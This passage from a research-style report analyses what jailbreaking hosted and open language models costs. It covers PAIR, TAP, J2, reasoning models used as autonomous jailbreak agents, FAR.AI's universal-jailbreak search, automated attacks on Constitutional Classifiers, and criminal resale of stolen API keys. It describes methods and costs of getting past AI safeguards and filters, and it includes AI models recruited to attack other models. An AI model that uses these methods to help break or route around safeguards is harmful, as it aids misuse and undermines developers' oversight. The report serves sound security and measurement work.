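The title's "twenty queries" is therefore a fair figure for the easier requests to the easier targets. The reported figure for Claude Instant, 13.7 queries, is low only because it leaves out the 97 requests that failed.

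PAIR's prompts often worked on models other than the one they were written for. Of the prompts that succeeded on Vicuna, 27 percent also succeeded on GPT-4. An attacker could therefore search in private on his own copy of Vicuna, much as a malware author tests against a private scanner, and send GPT-4 only the finished prompts. He would send GPT-4 about four queries per success, compared with 121 if he searched on it directly, but would get answers to about 24 of the 100 requests instead of 48. The results depend on the target. Prompts from Vicuna worked 1 percent of the time on Llama-2 and never on Claude 2.1.

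*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, another way to reduce the number of queries the target's developer can see. TAP generates several versions of a prompt and discards the unpromising ones before sending the rest to the target. It jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on more than 80 percent of requests, with fewer queries than earlier methods of its kind. The attacker still pays to generate the discarded prompts.

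### Getting a model to attack

Models with safety training usually refuse to write jailbreaks, so an attacker first has to get past his own model's safeguards. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, did this by briefly retraining open models on about 1,500 harmful examples. The retraining is inexpensive and done once per model, but the attacker needs a copy of the model to do it.

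In 2025 the company Scale AI described J2 ("jailbreaking to jailbreak"), a method for hosted models. A person jailbreaks one model so that it becomes willing to attack others, and that model then carries out the attacks, learning from its failed attempts. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, an attacker built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against GPT-4o 93 percent of the time, and one built on Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 91 percent of the time. The target can also be another copy of the attacker model.

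In J2, a person jailbreaks one model, which then writes jailbreaks for the attacker. Scale AI acknowledges that getting a model to answer every kind of harmful request is difficult, but the attacker only needs its help with writing jailbreaks. The person's skilled work becomes part of G. However, the attacker model's developer can stop this use by fixing the original jailbreak or closing the account, much as Google cut off PROMPTFLUX. Attackers can avoid this risk by retraining an open model instead.

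### What the 97.14 percent figure counts

Some newer models can attack other models without first being retrained or jailbroken. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave only written instructions to four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. These models plan in notes hidden from the target before they answer. Each held ten-turn conversations with nine target models about each of 70 harmful requests, starting with harmless messages and escalating gradually. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

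The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14 percent, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any target gave any attacker model a top-scoring reply at any point. Each request therefore had 36 conversations, containing 360 replies in total, in which to succeed. If each conversation had only a 10 percent chance of success (an invented figure), independent of the others, at least one of the 36 would succeed 97.7 percent of the time. A method that fails in most conversations could therefore still produce an overall rate this high. Financial Express repeated the figure in a 2026 article and sensibly warned against treating it as a universal success rate, but did not explain how the researchers had counted successes.

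Results for individual models are more informative, though each still pools several opponents. At least one of the four attacker models got a top-scoring reply from DeepSeek-V3 on 90 percent of requests, from GPT-4o on 61 percent, from o4-mini on 34 percent and from Claude 4 Sonnet on 3 percent, or two requests out of 70. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90 percent of requests, and Qwen3 on only 13 percent. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak. Individual replies seldom reached the top score. About 8 percent did on cybercrime, the most successful category, and about 2 percent did on drugs.

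Hagendorff and colleagues also put the 70 requests directly to the targets, without the conversations, and even the most compliant model gave top-scoring replies to only three. When DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, ran the conversations for a sample of requests, four of 900 replies reached the top score. The researchers conclude that reasoning ability is essential, but they tested only one attacker model without it. Mixtral, which is also not a reasoning model, had done well as the attacker in PAIR, though against older targets and under a different scoring rule.

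The paper describes jailbreaking as now "accessible to non-experts". But the attacker models did not appear to succeed when they were just briefly told to jailbreak the target. The instructions that worked explained how to handle refusals and suggested ways to persuade. The researchers improved these instructions through extensive testing and have not published them. A non-expert would need a copy of similar instructions, so the skilled work has moved to developing them.

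### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Panfilov and colleagues measured how much success depends on the capability of the two models. They paired 22 retrained open models with 29 targets, more than 600 combinations in all, and ran four attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their median curve for the success rate S is

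log [S / (1 − S)] = 1.73 × (log [a / (1 − a)] − log [t / (1 − t)]) − 0.79

where a and t are the exam scores of the attacker model and the target, written as fractions. S is the share of requests on which the best of the four methods succeeded within 25 attempts.

For example, the strongest attacker model in the study scored about 62 percent on the exam. By this formula, it would succeed on about 51 percent of requests to a target that scored 50 percent, 31 percent of those to an equally capable target, and 9 percent of those to a target that scored 80 percent. An attacker who keeps the same model therefore succeeds less often as developers release more capable targets, even if nobody blocks his prompts. When a stronger open model comes out, he can switch to it, and every older system still in use becomes easier to attack.

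Exam scores do not measure how much effort a developer puts into safety training. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than the curve predicts, perhaps because their training was unusually strict. Llama-2 models were also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Safety training probably also explains much of the gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 in Hagendorff and colleagues' results.

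Exam scores can also understate the ability of a model trained specifically to jailbreak others. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their curve may miss such cases, but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. The attacker would then have to pay for training again whenever the target changes.

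### Mistakes by the judge

The judge decides when the loop stops, so its mistakes affect the results and the cost of running the attack. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but it labeled 16 percent of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, an open safety model, mislabeled only 7 percent of the failed attacks, but it missed 47 percent of the real successes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount successes.

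Even a 7 percent error rate matters in a loop that stops at the first reported success. If errors were independent, 20 failed attempts would have a 77 percent chance of producing at least one false success. The real chance is probably lower, since many failures are plain refusals that any judge can recognise. A false success leaves the attacker with a useless answer when the loop stops, and if the judge misses a real success, the attacker has to pay for more queries.

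Panfilov and colleagues kept two attacker models fixed and changed only the judge. At least one of 25 attempts worked on about the same share of requests whichever judge they used. A better judge was better at picking out the prompt that had worked, but it did not lead to better prompts. Someone who knows the subject could read all 25 answers and find the right one without a good judge, but a novice would have more trouble.

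Automated search can also exploit a flawed scoring rule. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing anything about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

A top score does not guarantee that an answer is correct, because instructions can be detailed and alarming but still wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues scored 100 replies themselves and agreed closely with their judges, but they could verify the content of only some of the answers.

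### Automated search against human attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests had often used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose search methods, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence.

Two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, one by adding a protective text to the prompt and the other by retraining the model. The researchers attacked both with a model that they trained further on its own results, and it succeeded on 98 and 100 percent of HarmBench requests. But people still did skilled work for each defence, designing a way to score partial progress and giving the attacker model a description of the defence from the paper that introduced it. They also started from a private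 model with no safety training, which most attackers could not get.

One experiment compared software with people at prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material a model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios, the researchers also ran an automated search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts.

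At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them, with up to 800 queries for each. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario while the software had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the software, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the software.

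The software would probably do better with more runs, because its results varied a lot between runs. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several fresh starts might achieve more than one long search. An attacker can also copy software much more easily than he can recruit hundreds of skilled people. However, the participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and nobody measured how much working time each success took.

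With no added defence, the search succeeded on every task against Gemini 2.5 Pro but on only 75 percent against GPT-5 Mini, where it typically needed about four times as many queries. Adding a filter called PIGuard cut the search's success rate against Gemini to 71 percent, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74 to 39 percent. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix a model's plan before it reads any outside material, because their attack was certain to fail against them in most of the scenarios.

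### Weak targets, easy requests and free retries

Many high success rates were measured on models that few people would bother to attack. *AB jailbreaking*, which combines a refining loop with a search for strings to add to the prompt, reports an average success rate of 93 percent on five small, older models such as Llama-2 and Vicuna. That figure counts a request as a success if any of its variants worked. Individual variants worked 55.7 percent of the time.

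The requests also vary in difficulty. HarmBench includes both building weapons and writing spam, and a success rate counts each request equally, so a method that succeeds on 90 percent of them could still fail on the few that a serious criminal cares about. Chao and colleagues cut off every answer after 150 tokens, roughly 100 words, which is enough to show that a model has started to comply but not enough for detailed instructions.

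A simple defence might also have made the attacks less successful. Hagendorff and colleagues attached a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse firmly if the conversation had turned towards harm. In a test on ten requests with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker model, only five of 900 messages then led to a top-scoring reply. But they did not measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt, or test an attack adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues found that other defences based on added text stopped fixed attacks but failed against adapted ones.

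Query counts also leave out the attacker's risk of being detected. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to test whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, the targets refused 5,054 of 25,200 messages, about one in five, and the attacker models carried on. If developers had closed an account after every ten refusals (a hypothetical rule), an attacker would have lost roughly 500 accounts over the whole experiment, or about one every five conversations.

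## What an automated jailbreak costs against hosted models

An attacker who pays for every attempt needs to know what one success will cost, and a success rate doesn't measure that. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately, while the other complies only on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts would record a 100 percent attack success rate for both models, although the second took ten times as many attempts.

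### Cost per success

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a paper on defending against jailbreaks spread over several messages, use a simple correction:

cost per success = average effort per request / share of requests that succeed

This is g/p from the earlier formulas, measured in effort instead of money.

Success rates can understate how much a defence helps. On the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, a defence tested by Miah and colleagues cut an attack's success rate by a little more than half, from 98 to 46 percent, but the cost per success rose 3.9 times because the attacker also had to work longer on each request.

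Very large multipliers deserve more suspicion because they can depend on very few successes. TRACE, the paper's own defence, multiplied the cost of another attack by 122, but that attack succeeded on only two of 120 requests. One more success would have made the multiplier about 81, and one fewer about 244. Attackers can also switch methods. A third defence multiplied the cost of one attack by 31 but raised the cost of another by only a tenth, so it would do little to stop someone who could use either.

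Miah and colleagues measure effort in turns, attempts or iterations, depending on the attack, so they can compare defences but not attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations, which all attacks have in common. Against the open model Tulu 3 before its safety training, GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed templates all succeeded on every request within ten steps. But to succeed on half the requests, GCG needed about 59 trillion operations per request, PAIR about 11 trillion and the templates about 9 trillion.

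Automated jailbreaks cost very little to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed up to an hour on one graphics processor to run 200 requests with PAIR or the templates, and 3 to 10 hours with GCG. At a hypothetical $1 an hour for the processor, GCG would cost 1.5 to 5 cents per request and the others at most half a cent.

For an attack on a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, the calls that the developer can see may matter more than the computing. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, therefore deduct points from each success according to the number of calls it took. A success on the first call scores 1, and a later one scores

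1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where K is the number of extra calls and N is the most the attack may make. On the open model Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on 60 percent of requests and a method that rewrites each request only once succeeded on 61 percent. After the deduction, PAIR scored 48 percent and the single rewrite still scored 61.

The deduction indicates heavy use of calls but doesn't measure what those calls cost. Menon and Cheng chose the 0.2 themselves, and it lets an attack that succeeds only on its last permitted call keep 80 percent of its score. PAIR also used all 20 rounds every time, so each of its successes lost the maximum, and the result doesn't show how early it could have stopped.

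### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

All three papers tested open models, which lack the extra filters that developers put around hosted ones. The AI safety non-profit FAR.AI tested hosted models in June and July 2026 and reported the results in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They consist of 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions that make a refusal less likely, 17 ways of changing the form of the text, and 6 follow-up messages. The team adapted the techniques instead of copying them because developers tend to block prompts that circulate widely.

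The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced tester put together by hand. It tested them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it screened the combinations in three stages:

| Stage | Requests per field | Share that must succeed |
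|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 75% |

A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it passed all three stages in at least one field. The table below gives results for the newest model from each of four developers. The two columns of estimates come from a formula. They leave out biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search found nothing.

| Model | Found by random search, out of 1,000 | Found with expert choices, out of 500 | Spending per jailbreak found by random search | Estimated cost in one field | Estimated cost without screening |
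|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Random search needed about 16 combinations for each universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert needed only 1.3 and 2.2. Both did best against the same models in the same fields, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses faster, not discovered new ones. The expert wrote one list for all the models, and the dollar figures leave out the price of that work.

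These figures also leave out the cost of the tools. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and acknowledge that for anyone else the figures are useful for comparing models, not as absolute prices. In the earlier terms, $58 is g/p without G. If the toolkit had cost a hypothetical $50,000 to build and produced only the 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, each would have cost about $850.

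A universal jailbreak, however, can be reused. If a jailbreak that cost $58 to find worked on 100 requests before the developer blocked it, finding it would add 58 cents to the cost of each answer. FAR.AI did not measure how long its jailbreaks would have lasted, and it showed the developers an unredacted report before publishing.

The searches were also easy to notice. In the first stage alone, random search sent each model 40,000 requests. That was about 635 requests for each universal jailbreak it found on Grok 4.5 and 2,200 for each one on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

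*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". An attacker who can choose among models pays the price of the cheapest one to jailbreak that is good enough for his purpose. Stronger safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would not raise that price while Grok 4.5 could do the same job for $58. They would matter for a task that only Claude Fable 5 could do.

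### How the cost formula works

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, in one field, and has to make sure that it works. Timm and colleagues estimate his costs with a formula that, with their default settings, amounts to

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V/W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the text and what the developer charges for it. The part in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. The attacker first tries a candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. A share s of the candidates pass, and he tests each of these on 95 more requests. The total of 103 is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time and one that works 75 percent.

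V is the number of candidates in the pool. W is the sum of each candidate's chance of passing both tests, so V/W is the average number the attacker has to go through to find one that passes. When calculating W, Timm and colleagues ignore any candidate that worked on half the requests or fewer, and treat any that worked on more than 90 percent as fully reliable.

R corrects for near-duplicates. If ten successes are all versions of one trick, they reveal only one weakness, and an attacker searching at random would take longer to find it than to find any one of ten unrelated weaknesses. R is 1 if the successful candidates share no techniques except any that every candidate uses, and it rises as they share more.

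Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10 percent of candidates pass the first test, 2 percent pass both, and R is 1.5 (all invented figures). Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker tries an average of 50 candidates to find one that passes both tests. The cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $66. Skipping the first test and trying every candidate on all 103 requests would cost about $386. FAR.AI estimated that screening made a jailbreak 5 to 11 times cheaper.

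Different assumptions change the estimated prices but not the order of the models. For example, the median estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from $285 to $979 depending on the number of screening requests, and Grok 4.5 was cheaper to jailbreak in every case.

### What "over $14,200" means

When no candidate succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives no answer, so Timm and colleagues use a statistical rule instead. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. An attacker would then have to try at least about 330 candidates on average. They put the cost of such a search at $14,200.

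The $14,200 figure is a lower limit on the average cost, and a single attacker could spend less. If 3 candidates in 1,000 worked, someone who tried only 33 would have about a 10 percent chance of finding one. The figure is the same for every model and field in which FAR.AI found no working jailbreak, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any particular safeguard.

The zeros are less certain because the automated judges make mistakes. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the judges had counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes but missed 23.6 percent of the successes. If the judges missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score the required 75 percent.

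In biology, the judges missed a third of the real successes. If they missed the same share for every jailbreak, even a perfect one would score only 67 percent. The misses must have been uneven, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, random search's failure in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than the zeros in cyber, because the judges missed only 11 percent of real successes there.

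The limit also applies only to fixed combinations of these 67 techniques. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks such as PAIR, which Timm and colleagues say can work better against strong safeguards but would have cost too much to run for so many combinations and requests. They acknowledge that a model can pass their tests and still be insecure.

Newer models have come out since July. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, updates its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as developers release models. The tracker reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 that chance was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 on average against the first model and 18 against the second. Similar attempts probably tend to fail together, which would raise those numbers. But persistence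 seems to help, since iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

These rates measure success on single requests, so they cannot replace FAR.AI's prices for universal jailbreaks.

### People and software against Constitutional Classifiers

Claude Fable 5 did well partly because Anthropic has spent more than a year improving its safeguard classifiers. When the company tested an early version of the classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks. An attacker drawing on those prompts would have needed about 23 attempts per success instead of 1.2. The test used a fixed set of prompts, though, and attackers can adapt.

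Anthropic ran a public contest with up to $15,000 for anyone who found a universal jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats over seven days. Four of them got harmful answers to all eight test questions, but only one used a fully universal jailbreak. At $50 an hour, the wage assumed earlier for security experts, finding that jailbreak took about $185,000 worth of labour across all participants.

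Davies and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then automated the search. In November 2025 they attacked the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a similar input filter for OpenAI's GPT-5. Both attacks produced universal jailbreaks that worked on questions about biological misuse not used in the search.

| Target | Running cost | Queries |
|---|---|---|
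| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | $330 | 660,000 |
| GPT-5's input classifier | $210 | 800,000 |

Comparing $330 with $185,000 exaggerates what automation saved. The $330 paid only for running finished software, which took months to develop. If development cost $100,000 (an invented figure), a single jailbreak would cost $100,330 in total, while 100 jailbreaks would cost $1,330 each. The automated search also targeted only the classifiers. To stop the main model from refusing, Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak that a person had already found.

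The human labour figure is inflated in a different way, because it includes the hours of everyone who failed. A skilled person working alone might have needed far less time. The contest also took place months earlier, against a different version of the classifiers.

Both figures leave out the consequences of being detected. Automation replaced a great deal of labour but made the attack more conspicuous, because the software sent more than twice as many queries as there were chats in the whole contest, and the classifiers flagged many of those queries. Davies and colleagues used accounts that the developers had agreed not to ban, and they acknowledge that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account closed. An attacker would then have to spend money and time replacing it.

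The $330 attack on Sonnet 4.5 also shows that adaptive software, once built, can cost much less to run than FAR.AI's $14,200 search, so $14,200 is not a minimum for every attacker. But Sonnet 4.5 is older than Claude Fable 5, so we can't infer from this result what the same attack would cost against the newer model.

Timm and colleagues report that tests by FAR.AI and others have found the latest safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI much stronger than the previous ones. The same amount of expert time now produces very different results depending on the target. The 500 hand-made combinations that produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 produced none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, nor for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

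### Whether jailbroken models keep their abilities

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model's answers worse. Earlier research called this loss the jailbreak tax, and it can be large when, for example, the attacker disguises his request in a code that the model has to decipher. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss at Anthropic by applying 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and giving the models five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly on biology.

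The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1 percent of its usual accuracy on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7 percent when it had as much time as possible to reason. An attacker would therefore need about 1.5 times as many answers from Haiku 4.5 to get the same number of correct ones, but only 1.08 times as many from Opus 4.6. Both increases are small compared with the nearly fivefold difference between finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

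In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the automated attack by Davies and colleagues got 92 to 100 percent of a set of only 25 harmful prompts past Anthropic's classifiers and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5 percent. Some complicated codes also got past the classifiers more than half the time, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third, a loss that attackers can avoid if they can afford the automated attack.

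Timm and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they cite this work as evidence that the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions that mainly tested knowledge. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task instead of answering questions, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40 percent. Zhu and colleagues also reported the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and set of questions, which an attacker would have to find himself. They give developers the more cautious advice that a safety case, the argument that a model is safe to release, should not rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable.

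### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Researchers and developers often disagree about how much a particular jailbreak matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and a co-author write that developers listen to reports from FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, but dispute how severe the problems are and decide for themselves when to fix them. A shared severity scale could make these disputes easier to settle.

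Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale when it made Claude Fable 5 available again worldwide. Mitchell (2026) reported the draft on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of a common framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities.

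Kumari lists its four factors:

- **Capability gain:** what the jailbreak lets someone do that the safeguards would have prevented.
- **Capability scope:** how broad or powerful that ability is.
- **Ease of deployment:** how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily other people can find and reproduce it.

The factors about capability describe what an attacker gains. Ease of deployment roughly corresponds to the effort needed for each additional use of a jailbreak, and ease of discovery to the effort needed to find it. It makes sense to rate these separately because they can differ enormously. The attack on Constitutional Classifiers took months of research and hundreds of thousands of queries, but anyone who obtained the resulting jailbreak could have added it to a new question with almost no effort.

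That example also shows a problem with rating discovery. A jailbreak that is very hard to find becomes easy to obtain once its discoverer publishes or sells it, so a rating based on the original search could soon be too low.

The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks for now, so it can't be used to settle disagreements about the chemical and biological ones that FAR.AI also tests for. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to try the framework on a range of jailbreaks.

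## The criminal trade in jailbreaks and model access

Someone who finds a jailbreak can sell it, just as a programmer can sell a crypter. Sellers advertise forbidden help from language models on underground forums, sometimes by monthly subscription. But crypter customers expect a guarantee and regular updates, and there is little sign that jailbreak buyers get either.

### What sellers offer

Jailbreak prompts are the simplest product, but many are hard to sell because anyone can copy them for free from a web page. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, gathered 25 advertisements for such services from nine underground markets and forums in 2023. It also examined 198 projects on two public websites where people share chatbots. It found 127 jailbreak prompts on the web pages of 143 of these projects, so some projects used the same prompt.

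Sellers can more easily charge for a wrapper, a product that passes the customer's requests to a model somebody else built. WormGPT, one of the best-known, cost €109 a month in July 2023. Buyers may get little for their money. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes people who claimed to have developed a widely reported criminal chatbot, and who admitted in 2024 that it ran on a free model and that anyone could do as well or better by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT. In February 2026 Google reported that some sellers were still passing off jailbroken commercial models as their own. Criminals steal API keys to run these services, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

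An API key is a string of characters that lets a customer's software use a hosted model and identifies the account to bill. Criminals also trade ordinary chatbot accounts. Hughes and colleagues found an active resale market, partly because forum users kept reaching their usage limits and wanted cheap premium accounts. Not all unofficial resale is criminal. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a grey market in discounted access. Its buyers include researchers and students who want to use the model without bypassing its safeguards, but who cannot afford the official price or live where developers do not offer the service.

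Other sellers keep the jailbreak to themselves and sell what it produces. In 2023 one forum user offered fake nude images of women for $1 each, or 90 for $75. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time as a rough measure of whether safeguards work. A rising price could mean better safeguards, but it could also mean more customers or fewer sellers.

### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

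Microsoft has described in detail one business that sold model access. In late July 2024, it noticed someone using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images through the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives companies access to OpenAI's models. It sued ten unidentified people that December. Two months later, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The details below are Microsoft's side of a civil case.

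Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted them and supplied them to users, often with several tiers of service and payment. The network collected keys that customers had accidentally made public, though Microsoft does not know how it got all of them. It then resold access, along with detailed instructions for making harmful images.

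The service's users ran a program that let them request images without writing code. The program sent each request to a relay server, which forwarded it to Microsoft with a stolen key.

Stolen keys also reduced what the network stood to lose if its misuse was detected. Azure's monitoring system tracks how often each customer's requests trigger its filters, and Microsoft can warn or suspend a customer who triggers them too often. A failed prompt sent with a stolen key therefore counts against the company that owns the key. The thieves risk losing the key, but not an account in their own names. They still need a supply of new keys, and heavy misuse can attract attention, as it did in this case.

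The program also showed users when Azure had rejected a prompt for breaking the content rules, so they could test which prompts got through. The relay server logged the filter's results. Microsoft alleges that these features helped the defendants work out how to get past its filters. But every test went through Microsoft's servers, which normally store prompts for up to 30 days.

The complaint covers seven users, four of whom allegedly made harmful images. The other three apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules. Seven people are too few to represent the network's customers, but some of these seven seem to have wanted access to the model more than a jailbreak.

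A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members speculated about who the defendants were, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One sender, who was accusing other people and may have exaggerated, claimed that a relay had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the service and deterred members. The messages suggest that the seizure alarmed them, but Microsoft's announcement does not compare the use of stolen keys before and after it.

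### What forum users say about the products

Hughes and colleagues studied what criminals do with language models. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for words related to AI, and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later added threads up to July 2026. They used a language model to pick some of the threads, but its selections skewed towards long discussions about coding with AI, so they relied on random samples for a more representative picture.

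Until late 2024, sellers advertised criminal chatbots on most of the major forums. Other users mostly asked for free access or speculated about how the chatbots might change hacking. Many reviewers did not find them particularly useful, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used them to learn hacking or build working tools.

Interest then shifted to jailbreaking mainstream models, but from late 2024 users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week or even a few days. Crypter sellers' guarantees last about as long, but they include free re-wrapping. Hughes and colleagues describe people sharing and requesting jailbreaks, but no seller who promises to replace one that fails. That promise would be riskier for a jailbreak seller than for a crypter seller, because the jailbreak seller would have to test each replacement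 on the developer's own service.

Fraud is common in this trade too. Since January 2026, forum users have reported more scammers who pretend to resell access to Anthropic's Claude or upgrades to its most expensive plan.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread, also found little use of AI in the later stages of a crime. It divides the trade into six stages. The two in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only eight AI-related events out of more than 1,000. Most discussion of AI concerned the earlier stage of acquiring capabilities. Criminals may talk about AI more than they use it, or the posts may understate its use, since someone asking how to move stolen money has little reason to mention that a model wrote the phishing email.

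Google, by contrast, reported that the underground market for AI tools had matured in 2025 and that this had "lowered the barrier to entry" for less skilled criminals. They disagree partly because Google points to the number of tools on offer, while Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that tools worked for their buyers. Sophos' *AI in the underground* lists more products that criminals advertised in 2026, but its researchers had not checked whether the products did what the sellers claimed. Advertisements strongly suggest that sellers expect demand, but they are poor evidence that beginners have gained new abilities.

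### Open-weight models with the safeguards removed

A criminal can avoid needing fresh jailbreaks by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run. The developer cannot see what people ask the copy or repair it, so an old jailbreak keeps working. If somebody has removed the safeguards, the model will answer most harmful requests without a jailbreak.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched for uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Testing hundreds of thousands of models would have taken too long, so they mapped which models and training data each one came from, and used a smaller set of known examples to predict which others lacked safeguards. They identified 11,598, and all 84 that they checked at random were uncensored.

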